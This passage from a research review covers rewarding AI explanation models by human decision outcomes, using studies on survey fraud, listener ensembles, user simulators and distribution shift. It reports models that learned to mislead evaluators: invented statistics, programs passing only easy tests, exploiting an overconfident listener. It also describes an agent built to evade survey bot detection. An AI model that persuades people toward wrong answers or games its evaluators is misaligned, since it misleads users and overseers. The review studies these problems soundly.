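Some participants pass the work to a chatbot, and estimates of how many do so vary widely. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on two platforms in the summer of 2025, recording keystrokes and pasted text. They suspected AI-written answers from 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, although both groups had approval ratings above 98%. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers couldn't be certain who had used AI, but chance can't explain a difference this large. They found no sign of AI use in another version on Prolific that asked people not to use it. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced the quality of the answers.

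*Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of the Prolific participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. That is at most an upper bound on LLM use, because people also copy text for other reasons. Sehgal and colleagues had more direct data. They matched 408 workers' ChatGPT histories to their study sessions and found that ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1.0% of sessions, with no detectable rise over three years. Although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the cases, and even these heavy users seem to have done so in only about one session in twenty. The data leave out other chatbots, which three-quarters of the workers also used.

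A study of 13 survey suppliers, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, points the same way. Fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 of the suppliers looked AI-written, compared with around 16% of 400 responses from the other one. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, also argue that warnings about AI contamination are overstated. The strongest warning came from the political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI agent that answered surveys like a human and evaded detection, as the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts. Westwood showed that such fraud is possible, but it may still be rare.

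Rewards based on decisions are especially vulnerable to AI use by participants, because people usually record a decision with a click and Prolific's optional AI detector checks only open-ended text. About half of the AI-assisted sessions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions had clearly prohibited AI. Workers were also more likely to use ChatGPT in better-paid and longer studies, and many experiments with difficult decisions are both.

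The damage depends on what share of answers come from chatbots. In the Reddit study, Qwen was right 76% of the time when it stood in for readers, while people were right 51% of the time. If a chatbot like this made 1% of the decisions, measured accuracy would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. If it made 84% of them, measured accuracy would be about 72%, and training would mostly reward whatever persuades a chatbot. Shu and colleagues' volunteers were unpaid, so they at least had no financial reason to hand the work to a chatbot.

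### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Li and Yin set out to steer their readers, whereas Wen and colleagues asked whether ordinary training on approval would lead a model to mislead people without anyone intending it. For the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' replies.

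For programming, the researchers based the reward on how evaluators tested programs. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests for each program. A program therefore earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark, even if it failed the others.

Real evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to the reading questions, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs.

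| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Correct judgements, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 57.1% → 41.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 59.2% → 51.8% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 68.7% → 54.3% |

The middle figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After training, evaluators accepted 24.1 percentage points more of these wrong answers in the first reading run and 18.3 points more in programming. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the run, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't account for the increase. The evaluators hadn't stopped trying either, since those in programming spent slightly longer on the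 trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and some included invented statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. They also had fewer helper functions and a more tangled structure, which made them harder to read, so evaluators relied more on those tests.

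### What the re-analysis changed

Chandna and colleagues inspected the code and found that the model could seldom have answered the reading questions correctly. The program cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, roughly a tenth of its length, and GPT-4o classified 86 to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from the shortened text. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. In their replication, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. Because the model could seldom find the right answer and was not penalised for missing it, it could raise its reward only by arguing more convincingly.

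They then reran the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose with reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original run accuracy had stayed near 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing information, but one of their checks counts against that. When they cut the stories short again and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the change of model or the added reasoning must have mattered too. The comparison still shows that full stories brought most of the gain in accuracy.

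The re-analysis covered one of the three runs and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense code, but they did not retrain that model.

Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design. They argued that real evaluators can't check a long text in a few minutes, and that judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that companies with less computing power still face the problem. Chandna and colleagues answered that the paper never mentions these choices, and that the judges in the earlier research had other help in working out which argument was right.

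The reply is partly convincing for the reward model. An evaluator reading at normal speed gets through perhaps a fifth of the passage in three minutes, so a reward model without the story exaggerates a real limitation. The reply is weaker for the model that writes the arguments, because a developer who wants correct answers would not hide the text that contains them. The human results are still valid for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They show that people accept more wrong answers from a model that training has pushed to persuade, but they provide little evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect.

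### What carries over to rewards for correct decisions

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after training on human feedback, the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a set of marketplace conversations, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that misleading behaviour has occurred in deployed systems trained on user feedback. But they dispute whether Wen and colleagues' experiment measures how strong that incentive is in standard training.

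In Wen and colleagues' runs, the evaluators' share of correct judgements fell by 7 to 16 points. A reward for correct decisions measures that share, so training on it would have pushed the model away from the arguments and programs those runs produced. This protection needs test items with known answers, and it covers only the mistakes that readers make on those items.

Persuasion can still pay under a decision reward if the AI is usually right. Suppose that the AI's answers are right a share *a* of the time, and that a more persuasive style makes readers accept right answers more often by *R* and wrong ones more often by *W*. Their accuracy changes by

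$$a\,R-(1-a)\,W$$

If a persuasive style raises acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 20 points, readers' accuracy rises by 10 points when the AI is right 75% of the time and does not change when it is right half the time. Wen and colleagues' reading model was right about half the time, so making all its answers more persuasive would not have increased its reward. Exaggerated confidence worked in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study because the advice was right 78 to 90% of the time. Rewarding better decisions on those tasks would have favoured overconfidence, even though it made readers less likely to notice the adviser's mistakes.

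The reward also doesn't depend on whether the reasons are true. An invented statistic raises the score when it convinces readers of a right answer and lowers it when it convinces them of a wrong one. Li and Yin's altered scores are the clearest experimental case, because they had no connection to the AI's reasoning and still improved decisions in three tasks. An explanation model trained this way could learn to invent support whenever it is confident. On new cases it would then invent support for its confident mistakes too, and readers who had never needed to check its reasons would have no practice in checking them.

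## Would a more varied set of recipients help?

If exaggerated confidence helps sceptical readers and misleads trusting ones, a developer could train on both kinds of reader and hope that only explanations that help both survive. The clearest test of this idea used neural networks instead of people. In *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, Wang, White and colleagues (2021) had two networks play a guessing game. The speaker saw three pictures of coloured shapes and sent a message of up to ten tokens, and the listener had to work out which picture the speaker meant. The listener had already learned from correct descriptions such as "red square", and it stayed fixed while the speaker trained. The speaker's reward rose with the probability the listener gave to the right picture.

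Wang and colleagues then tested each speaker on new games, and also with new listeners that had learned from other descriptions of the same kind. Random guessing gives 33%.

| Tokens the speaker could use | Own listener, training games | Own listener, new games | New listener, training games | New listener, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99% | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| 51,000 | 98% | 94% | 37% | 36% |

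On new games, which correspond to new test items, the speaker with the large vocabulary looked slightly better than the other speaker. But changing the listener showed that it had learned almost nothing a new listener could use. Only about 1% of the tokens it sent related to the shapes and colours in the pictures.

The listener's overconfidence caused the problem. It had learned from descriptions that used a tiny part of the vocabulary, so a string of unrelated tokens should have left it undecided among the three pictures, yet it gave nearly all the probability to one of them. The speaker found strings that happened to push this listener towards the right picture, but a separately trained listener reacted to them differently.

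Wang and colleagues replaced the single listener with an ensemble of up to 30, each trained on different games from a different random start. They rewarded the speaker for the average probability the listeners gave to the right picture. Suppose a nonsense string makes one listener 99% sure of the right picture and leaves the others guessing among three pictures, while an ordinary phrase makes every listener 92% sure. The nonsense gets a higher reward if the speaker trains with that one listener, but its average across 30 listeners is only about 36%, compared with 92% for the phrase. As the ensemble grew, the speaker's accuracy with new listeners approached its accuracy with the ones it had trained on.

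The researchers also tried a population that needs less compute, made from one listener by switching off a random 10% of its units on each pass (dropout). It didn't help, even with 30 passes or a higher dropout rate. The variants assigned as much confidence to nonsense as the original listener did, presumably because they all came from the same trained network.

Even with an ensemble of 30 listeners, the speaker did not produce good English. About 48% of its tokens came from the vocabulary of shapes and colours, and it often repeated them. No person read the messages, so the experiment shows that variety among the listener networks helps the speaker communicate with another network of the same kind, which is easier than helping a human reader.

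### Recipients who learn the code

Human readers learn as they go, unlike Wang's listeners, which never changed. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, studied what happens when the listener learns alongside the speaker. Their speaker saw an object with six attributes, each with ten possible values, and described it in up to ten symbols that initially had no meaning. The listener had to reconstruct the object from the description. The two networks trained on 4,000 of the million possible objects.

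Rita and colleagues prove that the training loss, which both networks try to reduce, splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(X\mid M) + \mathbb{E}_{m}\,D_{KL}\big(\rho^{*}(\cdot\mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot\mid m)\big)$$

The first part measures ambiguity, the uncertainty about the object *X* that would remain after the message *M* even for an ideal listener ρ* that knows exactly how the speaker uses its symbols. The second part, the co-adaptation loss, is the distance between the ideal listener's guesses and those of the actual listener ρ. It is zero when the actual listener has fully learned the speaker's code.

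The problem was co-adaptation rather than ambiguity, which soon fell to almost nothing for new objects as well as for the training ones. The co-adaptation loss kept falling on the training objects but rose on new ones. The partners had settled on a code for the 4,000 training objects that didn't extend to the rest. Removing the co-adaptation loss from the speaker's training lowered the score on new objects by about 15 points. Having to be understood by a learner is therefore useful, and the harm comes from fitting one learner too closely.

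The best remedy was to discard the listener after every update of the speaker and train a new one from scratch, stopping its training when it no longer improved on separate objects. The share of attributes that a fresh listener recovered for unseen objects rose from 58% to 95%. Ordinary methods for limiting overfitting, applied to a listener kept throughout, reached 87% at best, and dropout alone reached 64%.

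When Rita and colleagues trained each new listener for too long on the speaker's messages, replacing listeners worked no better than keeping a permanent one. Replacement also helped less when there was more data. In a version with photographs of faces, restarting the listener raised the score from 39% to 69% when the networks were trained on a hundredth of the images, but only from 94% to 97% when they were trained on all of them.

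Human readers already share a language with the explanation model, so they are less likely to develop a private code with it, though feedback after every decision could still teach them one.

### When one listener was enough

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) trained language models against a single simulated listener, and the benefit carried over to people. The models answered trivia questions and were meant to convey how sure they were, and the listener, another language model, accepted or rejected each answer. Training favoured correct answers that the listener accepted and wrong ones that it rejected, and treated an accepted wrong answer as the worst outcome.

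Five people recruited on Mechanical Turk then judged answers from one of the models before and after training, leaving out questions they already knew the answers to. They accepted 17 wrong answers after training instead of 32, and 30 correct ones instead of 31. The published counts imply that their decisions were right 69% of the time after training, compared with 52% before. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that was not used in training, the share of truthful answers rose from 27% to 55%. With training on correctness alone, without a listener, it was 39%. The model also said "I don't know" more often, and the share of informative answers fell from 99% to 90%.

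Several differences could explain why LACIE avoided the failure that Wang and colleagues found, and no experiment has separated them. The language available to the speaker probably mattered. LACIE's models began with fluent English, and Wang's speaker did much better with strangers when it had only 15 relevant words to choose from. LACIE's training also put much less pressure on the speaker to exploit the listener. It ran for at most 250 steps on about 14,000 pairs of answers that the model had written beforehand, so the model never generated new answers during training that could have exposed weak points in the listener.

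The listener's task was also different. The researchers hid the answer from the listener, so it had to judge by how confident the reply sounded. Unlike Qwen in the Reddit study, it could hardly rely on its own knowledge. It had also learned from human writing, so a phrase like "I'm not too sure" probably affected it much as it affects a person.

However, LACIE's test with people used only five carefully screened workers, so it can show that the benefit reaches some human readers but not readers in general. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, report another success with a single listener, though without human readers. Their model predicts which of two generated pictures people prefer. Half of its accuracy reward depended on whether a fixed listener, given the model's reasoning but not its answer, favoured the same picture as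 people did. On pictures from newer image generators, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%.

### Do varied simulated users carry over to real people?

Direct tests with people have appeared only recently, and most are of chat assistants and customer-service agents, not explanations. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of a small assistant in simulated conversations, varying only the simulated user from copy to copy. The reward came from language-model judges, so it was not based on outcomes.

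Three of the four simulated users were a language model told to play a person. The second version opened the conversation with a real person's message, and the third added a random persona, such as an impatient user. The fourth simulator was trained on a large collection of real people's messages to ChatGPT. The table compares the assistants on a benchmark of real requests and shows the judges' scores (out of 100) when each assistant talked with the simulator it was trained with and with a new simulator based on different real conversations.

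| Simulated user in training | Beat the untrained assistant | Score with its own partner | Score with the new simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 55% | 88.5 | 73.0 |
| Role-play, real opening message | 60% | 86.8 | 74.7 |
| Role-play, varied personas | 61% | 83.8 | 76.8 |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68% | 82.5 | 82.8 |

The scores with training partners aren't comparable with one another, because role-played users are easier to please. In the last column, where every assistant faces the same partner, the varied personas closed only part of the gap. Personas added almost nothing on the benchmark once the role-play used real opening messages.

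Suh and colleagues then had 283 people on Prolific write texts with two assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained on plain role-play to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance, and the one trained with the simulator based on real messages 58% of the time. The study with people did not include the persona version. On the benchmark, a larger role-playing model did not produce a better assistant, but a larger simulator trained on real messages did.

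*StudentSim* (2026) applied the same idea to explanations by training a chess tutor against a simulator fitted to the behaviour of many students. In a study with people, this tutor did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. Both studies favour a simulator based on real behaviour over a language model imitating it, but neither shows that several simulators are better than one.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) is the most direct test of variety. A search program wrote instructions for many kinds of simulated customer and kept those whose conversations resembled real ones and covered their range. The researchers then trained two copies of a customer-service agent on successful conversations, one with only the default simulated customer and the other with a mixture of default and varied ones. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed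 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other agent. It also took fewer unwanted actions (10.2% compared with 18.6%). If the chats were split evenly and independent of one another, a gap in task completion this large would arise by chance about one time in four. A task-by-task comparison gave a stronger result, with the agent trained on the mixture having about twice the odds of success, but 36 people are too few for a firm conclusion.

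The source of the variety also seems to matter. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), researchers asked a simulated user to be less forthcoming, vary its tone and show frustration. This made it more realistic in some ways but less so in others; for instance, it expressed too much uncertainty. Changing the model that simulates the user can have a larger effect. *Unlocking Proactivity in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026) reports that six models given identical personas differed so much in strictness that untrained agents almost never succeeded with one of them.

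Randomness can help too. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents against a simulated user built on one language model and tested them with a user built on another. When the training user's replies were nearly predictable, success with the new user rose and then fell as training continued. Agents trained with more random replies held up better. Dropout failed in Wang's game, but the random variants there all had the same misplaced confidence, whereas the randomness in *LOGIGEN* changed what the user said.

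### One explanation for everyone, or one for each reader

A varied pool can also reward explanations that change with the reader. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, tested this in Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players interrupt a question as soon as they think they know the answer. An AI suggested answers, and a program chose which explanations to show with them. It could highlight important words, show similar past questions, list alternative answers, or advise the player whether to answer now. The program started with no knowledge of a player and learned from the player's results, with earlier correct answers counting for more. This outcome-grounded reward comes directly from people's decisions, with no simulator.

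Twenty trivia enthusiasts and twenty crowdworkers took part in separate experiments. The enthusiasts did better when the program chose which explanations to show than when they saw all of them, and better than the AI playing alone. The crowdworkers matched the AI but did only slightly better with chosen explanations than with all of them. They answered only 60 questions each, about as many as the program needed to settle on its preferences for the enthusiasts, so it may not have had time to learn much about them. With about four crowdworkers per condition, the difference could also be due to chance.

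Feng and Boyd-Graber wanted to train one program on both experts and novices but did not, because crowdworkers find Quizbowl too hard without help. It is therefore still unknown whether a program that has learned from experts can serve novices from the first question.

In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tailored explanations of image classifiers to listeners with different interests or technical knowledge, such as a doctor and a patient. Their method ranks candidate explanations by the sum of a score for how many of their claims are true of the image and the probability that the listener recovers the classifier's prediction. The truth score gives some protection against the nonsense that Wang's speaker produced. But the listener has to recover the prediction even when it is wrong, so the method also rewards clear explanations of wrong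 predictions.

### Choosing human recipients

The most important difference between human readers and the listener networks in Wang's game is that people share habits. Each network had its own quirks, so any separately trained listener exposed the failure. A new volunteer from the same website may share the others' beliefs about typing errors and so fail to expose it. A developer therefore needs to hold out whole groups, such as all the moderators or everyone from one recruitment platform, and not only individuals.

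The same reasoning applies to the training pool. Suppose, as an invented figure, that a style of explanation typically does 8 points better or worse with a particular group than with people in general. If a developer recruits from one group, their estimate of how well the style works will typically be off by 8 points, however many people take part. With four groups, the typical error falls to 8/√4, or 4 points. If the developer picks the best of 20 equally good candidates, then by the earlier formula, differences between groups alone would inflate the winner's score by 15 points with one group and 7.5 with four.

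Skill, first language and platform are sensible ways to divide people, because each plausibly changes how someone reads an explanation. A platform adds useful variety only if its participants read the explanations themselves. If most of them pass the questions to a chatbot, as Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, the platform mostly adds a chatbot's answers.

With four groups, a developer could train four times, leaving out a different group each time, and compare how well each group does when it is included in training and when it is left out. Reserving one group for the final test, preferably the one most like the eventual users, takes a single training run but gives only one sample of how much groups differ.

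Rita and colleagues' result suggests replacing recipients during training and limiting how many items each one decides with feedback. Suh and colleagues warn that a recipient simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant changes. A simulator like the one in HD-RL, fitted once to decisions about early hints, may no longer match the decisions of people who read later ones. To keep it up to date, the developer can show the current explanations to new people and refit the simulator to their decisions.

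Replacing recipients with new ones has a drawback if the real users will be regulars. An explanation that uses a term which takes a few days to learn will score badly with newcomers, even if the term is worth learning. Testing explanations on a small group of long-term readers, whose results don't affect the reward, would show whether this happens.

### The average reader or the worst-served group

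Once the pool contains several groups, the developer has to decide how to combine their results. For example, 75% of the readers might be fluent in English and 25% might have limited English. One explanation of a suspicious post might point to its unnatural slang, and another to two facts in the post that contradict each other.

| Explanation | Fluent readers correct | Limited-English readers correct | Average over the pool | Worst-served group |
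|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to slang | 80% | 50% | 72.5% | 50% |
| Points to the contradiction | 70% | 66% | 69.0% | 66% |

A reward based on the average selects the slang explanation, while one based on the worst-served group selects the one about the contradiction. The average would also select the latter if readers with limited English made up more than 38% of the pool, so recruitment partly determines which explanation is selected. If the system can identify each reader's group, it can show each group the explanation that suits it best and reach an average of 76.5%.

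Rewarding the average score is reasonable when the pool matches the eventual users and a mistake does equal harm whoever makes it. Rewarding the worst-served group's score protects people whom recruitment has underrepresented, but it makes the reward noisier. Suppose five groups each have a 65% chance of getting any decision right, and each makes 40 decisions. The lowest of the five measured scores will be about 56% on average, and training will be steered towards whichever group was unlucky. If one group ignores explanations and stays near 50%, every candidate gets about the same reward, so the reward can't guide training.

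Rewarding a smaller gap between groups would be a mistake, because training can close the gap by making the group that does well do worse. In *Know your audience*, Singh, Saxe and colleagues (2022) trained a speaker by rewarding it more when one listener identified a picture and another failed to. When the second listener saw the pictures in grey, the speaker stopped naming objects and mentioned only colours. On everyday photographs, both listeners ended up much less accurate than before training. The speaker learned how its listeners differed using only the reward, so a developer should expect an explanation model to be able to do the same with groups of readers.

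### What variety can cost, and what it can miss

A broad pool of recipients may favour bland, general explanations. Suppose an explanation written for one group leads 85% of that group and 55% of everyone else to the right answer, while a general one leads 65% of every group to it. With two equal groups, the specific explanation scores higher on average, 70% to 65%. With three they tie, and with more the general one scores higher. If the reward depends on the worst-served group, the general one scores higher even with two groups.

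Experiments with agents hint at this effect. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes agents trained with simulated users who left out information the agents needed. In one set of tests, these agents did no better than others with less forthcoming users. Their performance dropped less when users became less forthcoming, but only because they had done worse with forthcoming users.

An ensemble also can't remove a weakness that its members share. If every simulator's errors have the same spread, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the error of an average over *n* simulators is

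$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

times the error of one. With 30 simulators whose errors are unrelated, this is 18%. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 72%, hardly better than the 77% that five simulators would give. Wang's listeners had separate training games and no parts in common, so their errors on nonsense were probably close to unrelated. The networks in HD-RL's simulator have much more in common.

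Using language models from different companies would reduce some of this overlap, but the models may all differ from people in the same way. Several strong models could recognise machine-written posts without help, and a developer could mistake their agreement for evidence that the hints work for everyone.

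## What happens when the decisions people face differ from those in training?

Even if the recipients in training match the eventual users, they make their decisions under conditions the developer chose. In the Reddit study, a machine wrote half the posts, both kinds of mistake counted equally, and first-round volunteers learned the right answer after each post. On a real forum, people write most of the posts, a false accusation may drive a member away, and nobody reveals the answer. Moderators may also have less time than the volunteers and face harder posts. The reward depends on how people decide under the training conditions, so an explanation that earned a high reward may do badly under others.

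### When machine-written posts are rare

Shu and colleagues estimate that readers of HD-RL's hints are 63.7% accurate. This is the average of the readers' accuracy on equal numbers of human-written posts (66.6%) and machine-written posts (60.7%).

If machines write only 5% of the posts on a forum and both rates hold, 50 of every 1,000 posts are machine-written, and readers catch about 30 of them. They also flag about 317 of the 950 human-written posts. Their accuracy is 66.3%, slightly higher than in the experiment, but someone who answered "human" every time would score 95%. Only about 9% of the 347 posts that readers flag are machine-written.

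If *b* is the share of machine-written posts, readers with the hints do better than someone who always answers "human" when

$$0.607\,b > 0.334\,(1-b)$$

which requires *b* to be above about 35%. By the same reasoning, they do better than someone who always answers "machine" when *b* is below about 63%. The even split in the experiment is close to the middle of the range where the hints improve accuracy.

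HD-RL's hints still carry some information outside that range. Readers who see them are 1.8 times as likely to flag a machine-written post as a human-written one (60.7% against 33.4%), and this ratio does not depend on the mix of human and machine posts. For the hints that an AI judge preferred, the ratio is 1.04, so a flag from those readers is almost no evidence that a post is machine-written. HD-RL could therefore keep its advantage over the baselines when the mix changes, even though its 63.7% accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a moderator would do.

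All of this assumes that readers behave the same way when machine-written posts are rare, which is doubtful, because readers who notice that the answer is nearly always "human" will probably flag fewer posts. In a standard model of such judgements, a reader forms an impression of how machine-like each post is and flags those above a cutoff. If the impressions follow normal distributions and readers raise their cutoff until they flag only 10% of human-written posts, they would catch 28% of machine-written ones. Accuracy would rise by about 20 points, to 87%, without any improvement in the hints, and 13% of flagged posts would be machine-written.

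The hints should also change with the share of posts that machines write. Qwen, which HD-RL trains to write the hints, can correctly classify about 86% of posts as human- or machine-written when half are machine-written. If it errs equally often on both kinds, about 86% of the posts it labels machine-written really are. At the same error rates, that figure falls to 24% when machines write only 5% of posts. A hint pointing to "carefully balanced disclaimers" as a sign of machine writing would then mislead readers about three times in four. The model is given only the post, so it cannot adjust its hints to the forum.

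### Studies in which the AI is wrong too often

The AI's error rate raises a similar problem. Researchers who want to know whether people catch an AI's mistakes need plenty of mistakes, so they often include more than users would see in practice. The AI was wrong on half the exam problems in Palod and colleagues' study and on a quarter of the meals in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave participants 50 tasks in ten blocks of five, with one wrong prediction in each block. Their AI was right 80% of the time, although the underlying model had reached 86% on its test data.

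When the AI is often wrong, an outcome-grounded reward can favour explanations that make people distrust everything. Suppose that a general warning, such as "this answer may contain subtle errors", makes readers accept wrong answers 20 percentage points less often and right answers 4 points less often. If *w* is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, the warning changes readers' accuracy by 20*w* − 4(1 − *w*) points.

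| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Effect of the warning on readers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | +8.0 points |
| 20% | +0.8 points |
| 5% | −2.8 points |

The warning helps only when more than one answer in six is wrong. A developer who trained with an AI that errs 20% of the time would keep it, but users of an AI that errs 5% of the time would be worse off. Those users might still want it if accepting a wrong answer does more than 3.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

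People's reactions also depend on the error rate, so the 20 and 4 points would not stay fixed. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, by Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, reports large randomised experiments that measured how often laypeople revised their own predictions to match a model's. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed could affect this measure of trust.

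Which display works best can also depend on the AI's accuracy. In two experiments, participants had help from one of three classifiers of varying accuracy. Only one of the experiments showed the AI's confidence. Showing it led to better joint decisions when the classifier was more accurate than the average person and to worse ones when it was less accurate. Whether a reward favours showing confidence would therefore depend on the accuracy of the classifier used when measuring it.

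Outside a study, people often have little chance to see how accurate a model is. According to Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, they then tend to judge it by how often it agrees with them on tasks they feel sure of. This could be a particular problem for HD-RL's hints, because many readers feel sure that informal, personal writing is human. Without feedback, they may distrust a correct hint that contradicts them.

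### People and AI on unfamiliar cases

The kinds of cases people face can change even if the mix of right answers does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *You'd Better Stop!* examines how people rely on machine-learning models when it occurs. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) created such a shift by training simple AI models on one part of a dataset, then testing people and the AI on cases from both parts.

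In two of the tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial or would reoffend within two years. The AI had learned only from defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the unfamiliar cases were younger defendants. In the third task, people read a short online biography and picked one of five professions. The AI had learned from biographies of 281 characters or more, and the unfamiliar ones were shorter. For each task, 1,296 workers on Mechanical Turk judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The table compares people who had no AI help with the AI alone.

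| Task | Familiar cases, people | Familiar cases, AI | Unfamiliar cases, people | Unfamiliar cases, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

In the first task, someone who copied the AI would gain 7.5 points on older defendants and lose about one point on younger ones. A reward measured only on older defendants would therefore favour explanations that persuade people to agree with the AI, but these explanations would not help with younger defendants. Cases can also become harder for an AI without becoming harder for people, as with the short biographies, on which people did better.

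Liu and colleagues divided the workers into six groups of 216. One group had no help. The others first practised on examples with the AI's prediction and coloured highlights on the features or words that mattered most. Some could also change a defendant's details or delete words from a biography and see how the prediction changed. After practising, some groups worked alone and others kept the AI's predictions and explanations.

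On familiar cases, every group did worse than the AI alone. On unfamiliar ones, the groups roughly matched the AI in the two crime tasks but still did worse than it on biographies. No kind of help made a detectable difference in the crime tasks. With biographies, people who had the AI's help on screen did better than people who worked alone, including those who had practised with explanations. They did better on the long biographies and, in nearly every comparison, on the short ones, so the benefit carried over to unfamiliar biographies. However, the help also led people to accept more of the AI's wrong answers on the unfamiliar biographies.

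People's answers matched the AI's about 10 points less often for younger defendants than for older ones. In the first crime task, they also matched its wrong answers less often. Liu and colleagues suggest that people seem to recognise when the AI is more likely to be wrong. This is doubtful, because the same pattern appeared among people who had never seen the AI's predictions, whose judgements must have differed from the AI's for some other reason. For biographies, agreement with the AI was slightly higher on the unfamiliar cases.

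The results for interactive explanations are another reason not to rely on ratings. Workers in the crime tasks found these explanations more useful than static ones but did not make better decisions with them. In the reoffending task, people who had used interactive explanations were more likely to name race and sex among the features that influenced them most.

These experiments exaggerate the typical shift because Liu and colleagues chose the splits and the random sample of test cases that made the AI's accuracy fall most. They also made each right answer equally common in every group, so the results don't show what happens when one answer becomes rare. The models were simple linear classifiers, and no one had trained the explanations on people's decisions.

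A good average on new cases can also hide failures. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models for diagnosing illness from chest X-rays at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another, although their average performance there was high. A developer who tries explanations on new cases should therefore look at the results for each kind of case separately.

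### Training on forecasts instead of choices

The best evidence that gains can survive a change of subject comes from a reward based on how sure people are of their answers. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes a paragraph about a topic, and a reader later uses it to give a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The paragraphs help by expressing doubt. For example, one about a racing-car engineer states 75% confidence in the claim that he was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari.

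The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer is right 70% of the time. A reader who gives it 70% scores

$$0.7\log 0.7 + 0.3\log 0.3 = -0.61$$

on average. Overconfidence at 95% lowers the score to −0.93, and 50% scores −0.69. A reward for picking the right answer would be the same at 70% and 95%, since the reader picks the same answer.

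HD-RL's reward also uses a logarithm, but of the share of readers expected to choose correctly. If a post has a 70% chance of being machine-written, that reward is highest on average when 70% of readers answer "AI", without any individual reader learning that the chance is 70%. Accuracy would be highest if all of them answered "AI".

Band and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in two stages. In the first, Llama wrote many answers to the same request, and a stronger model summarised them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared. Llama then learned to write such summaries directly. The second stage was reinforcement learning with the logarithmic reward. The reader in this stage was a pair of small models that imitated a larger language model's forecasts, so the reward was two steps removed from people.

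Two penalties made this reader harder to exploit. The small models' probabilities did not have to add up to 100%, so a paragraph might lead them to give 90% to each of two rival answers and earn a high reward whichever was right. The first penalty therefore takes away more than one point for each unit by which the total misses 1. In this example it removes over 0.8, and the paragraph ends up with a lower score than an honest fifty-fifty forecast. The other penalty, like one of HD-RL's, limits drift from the starting model. It is

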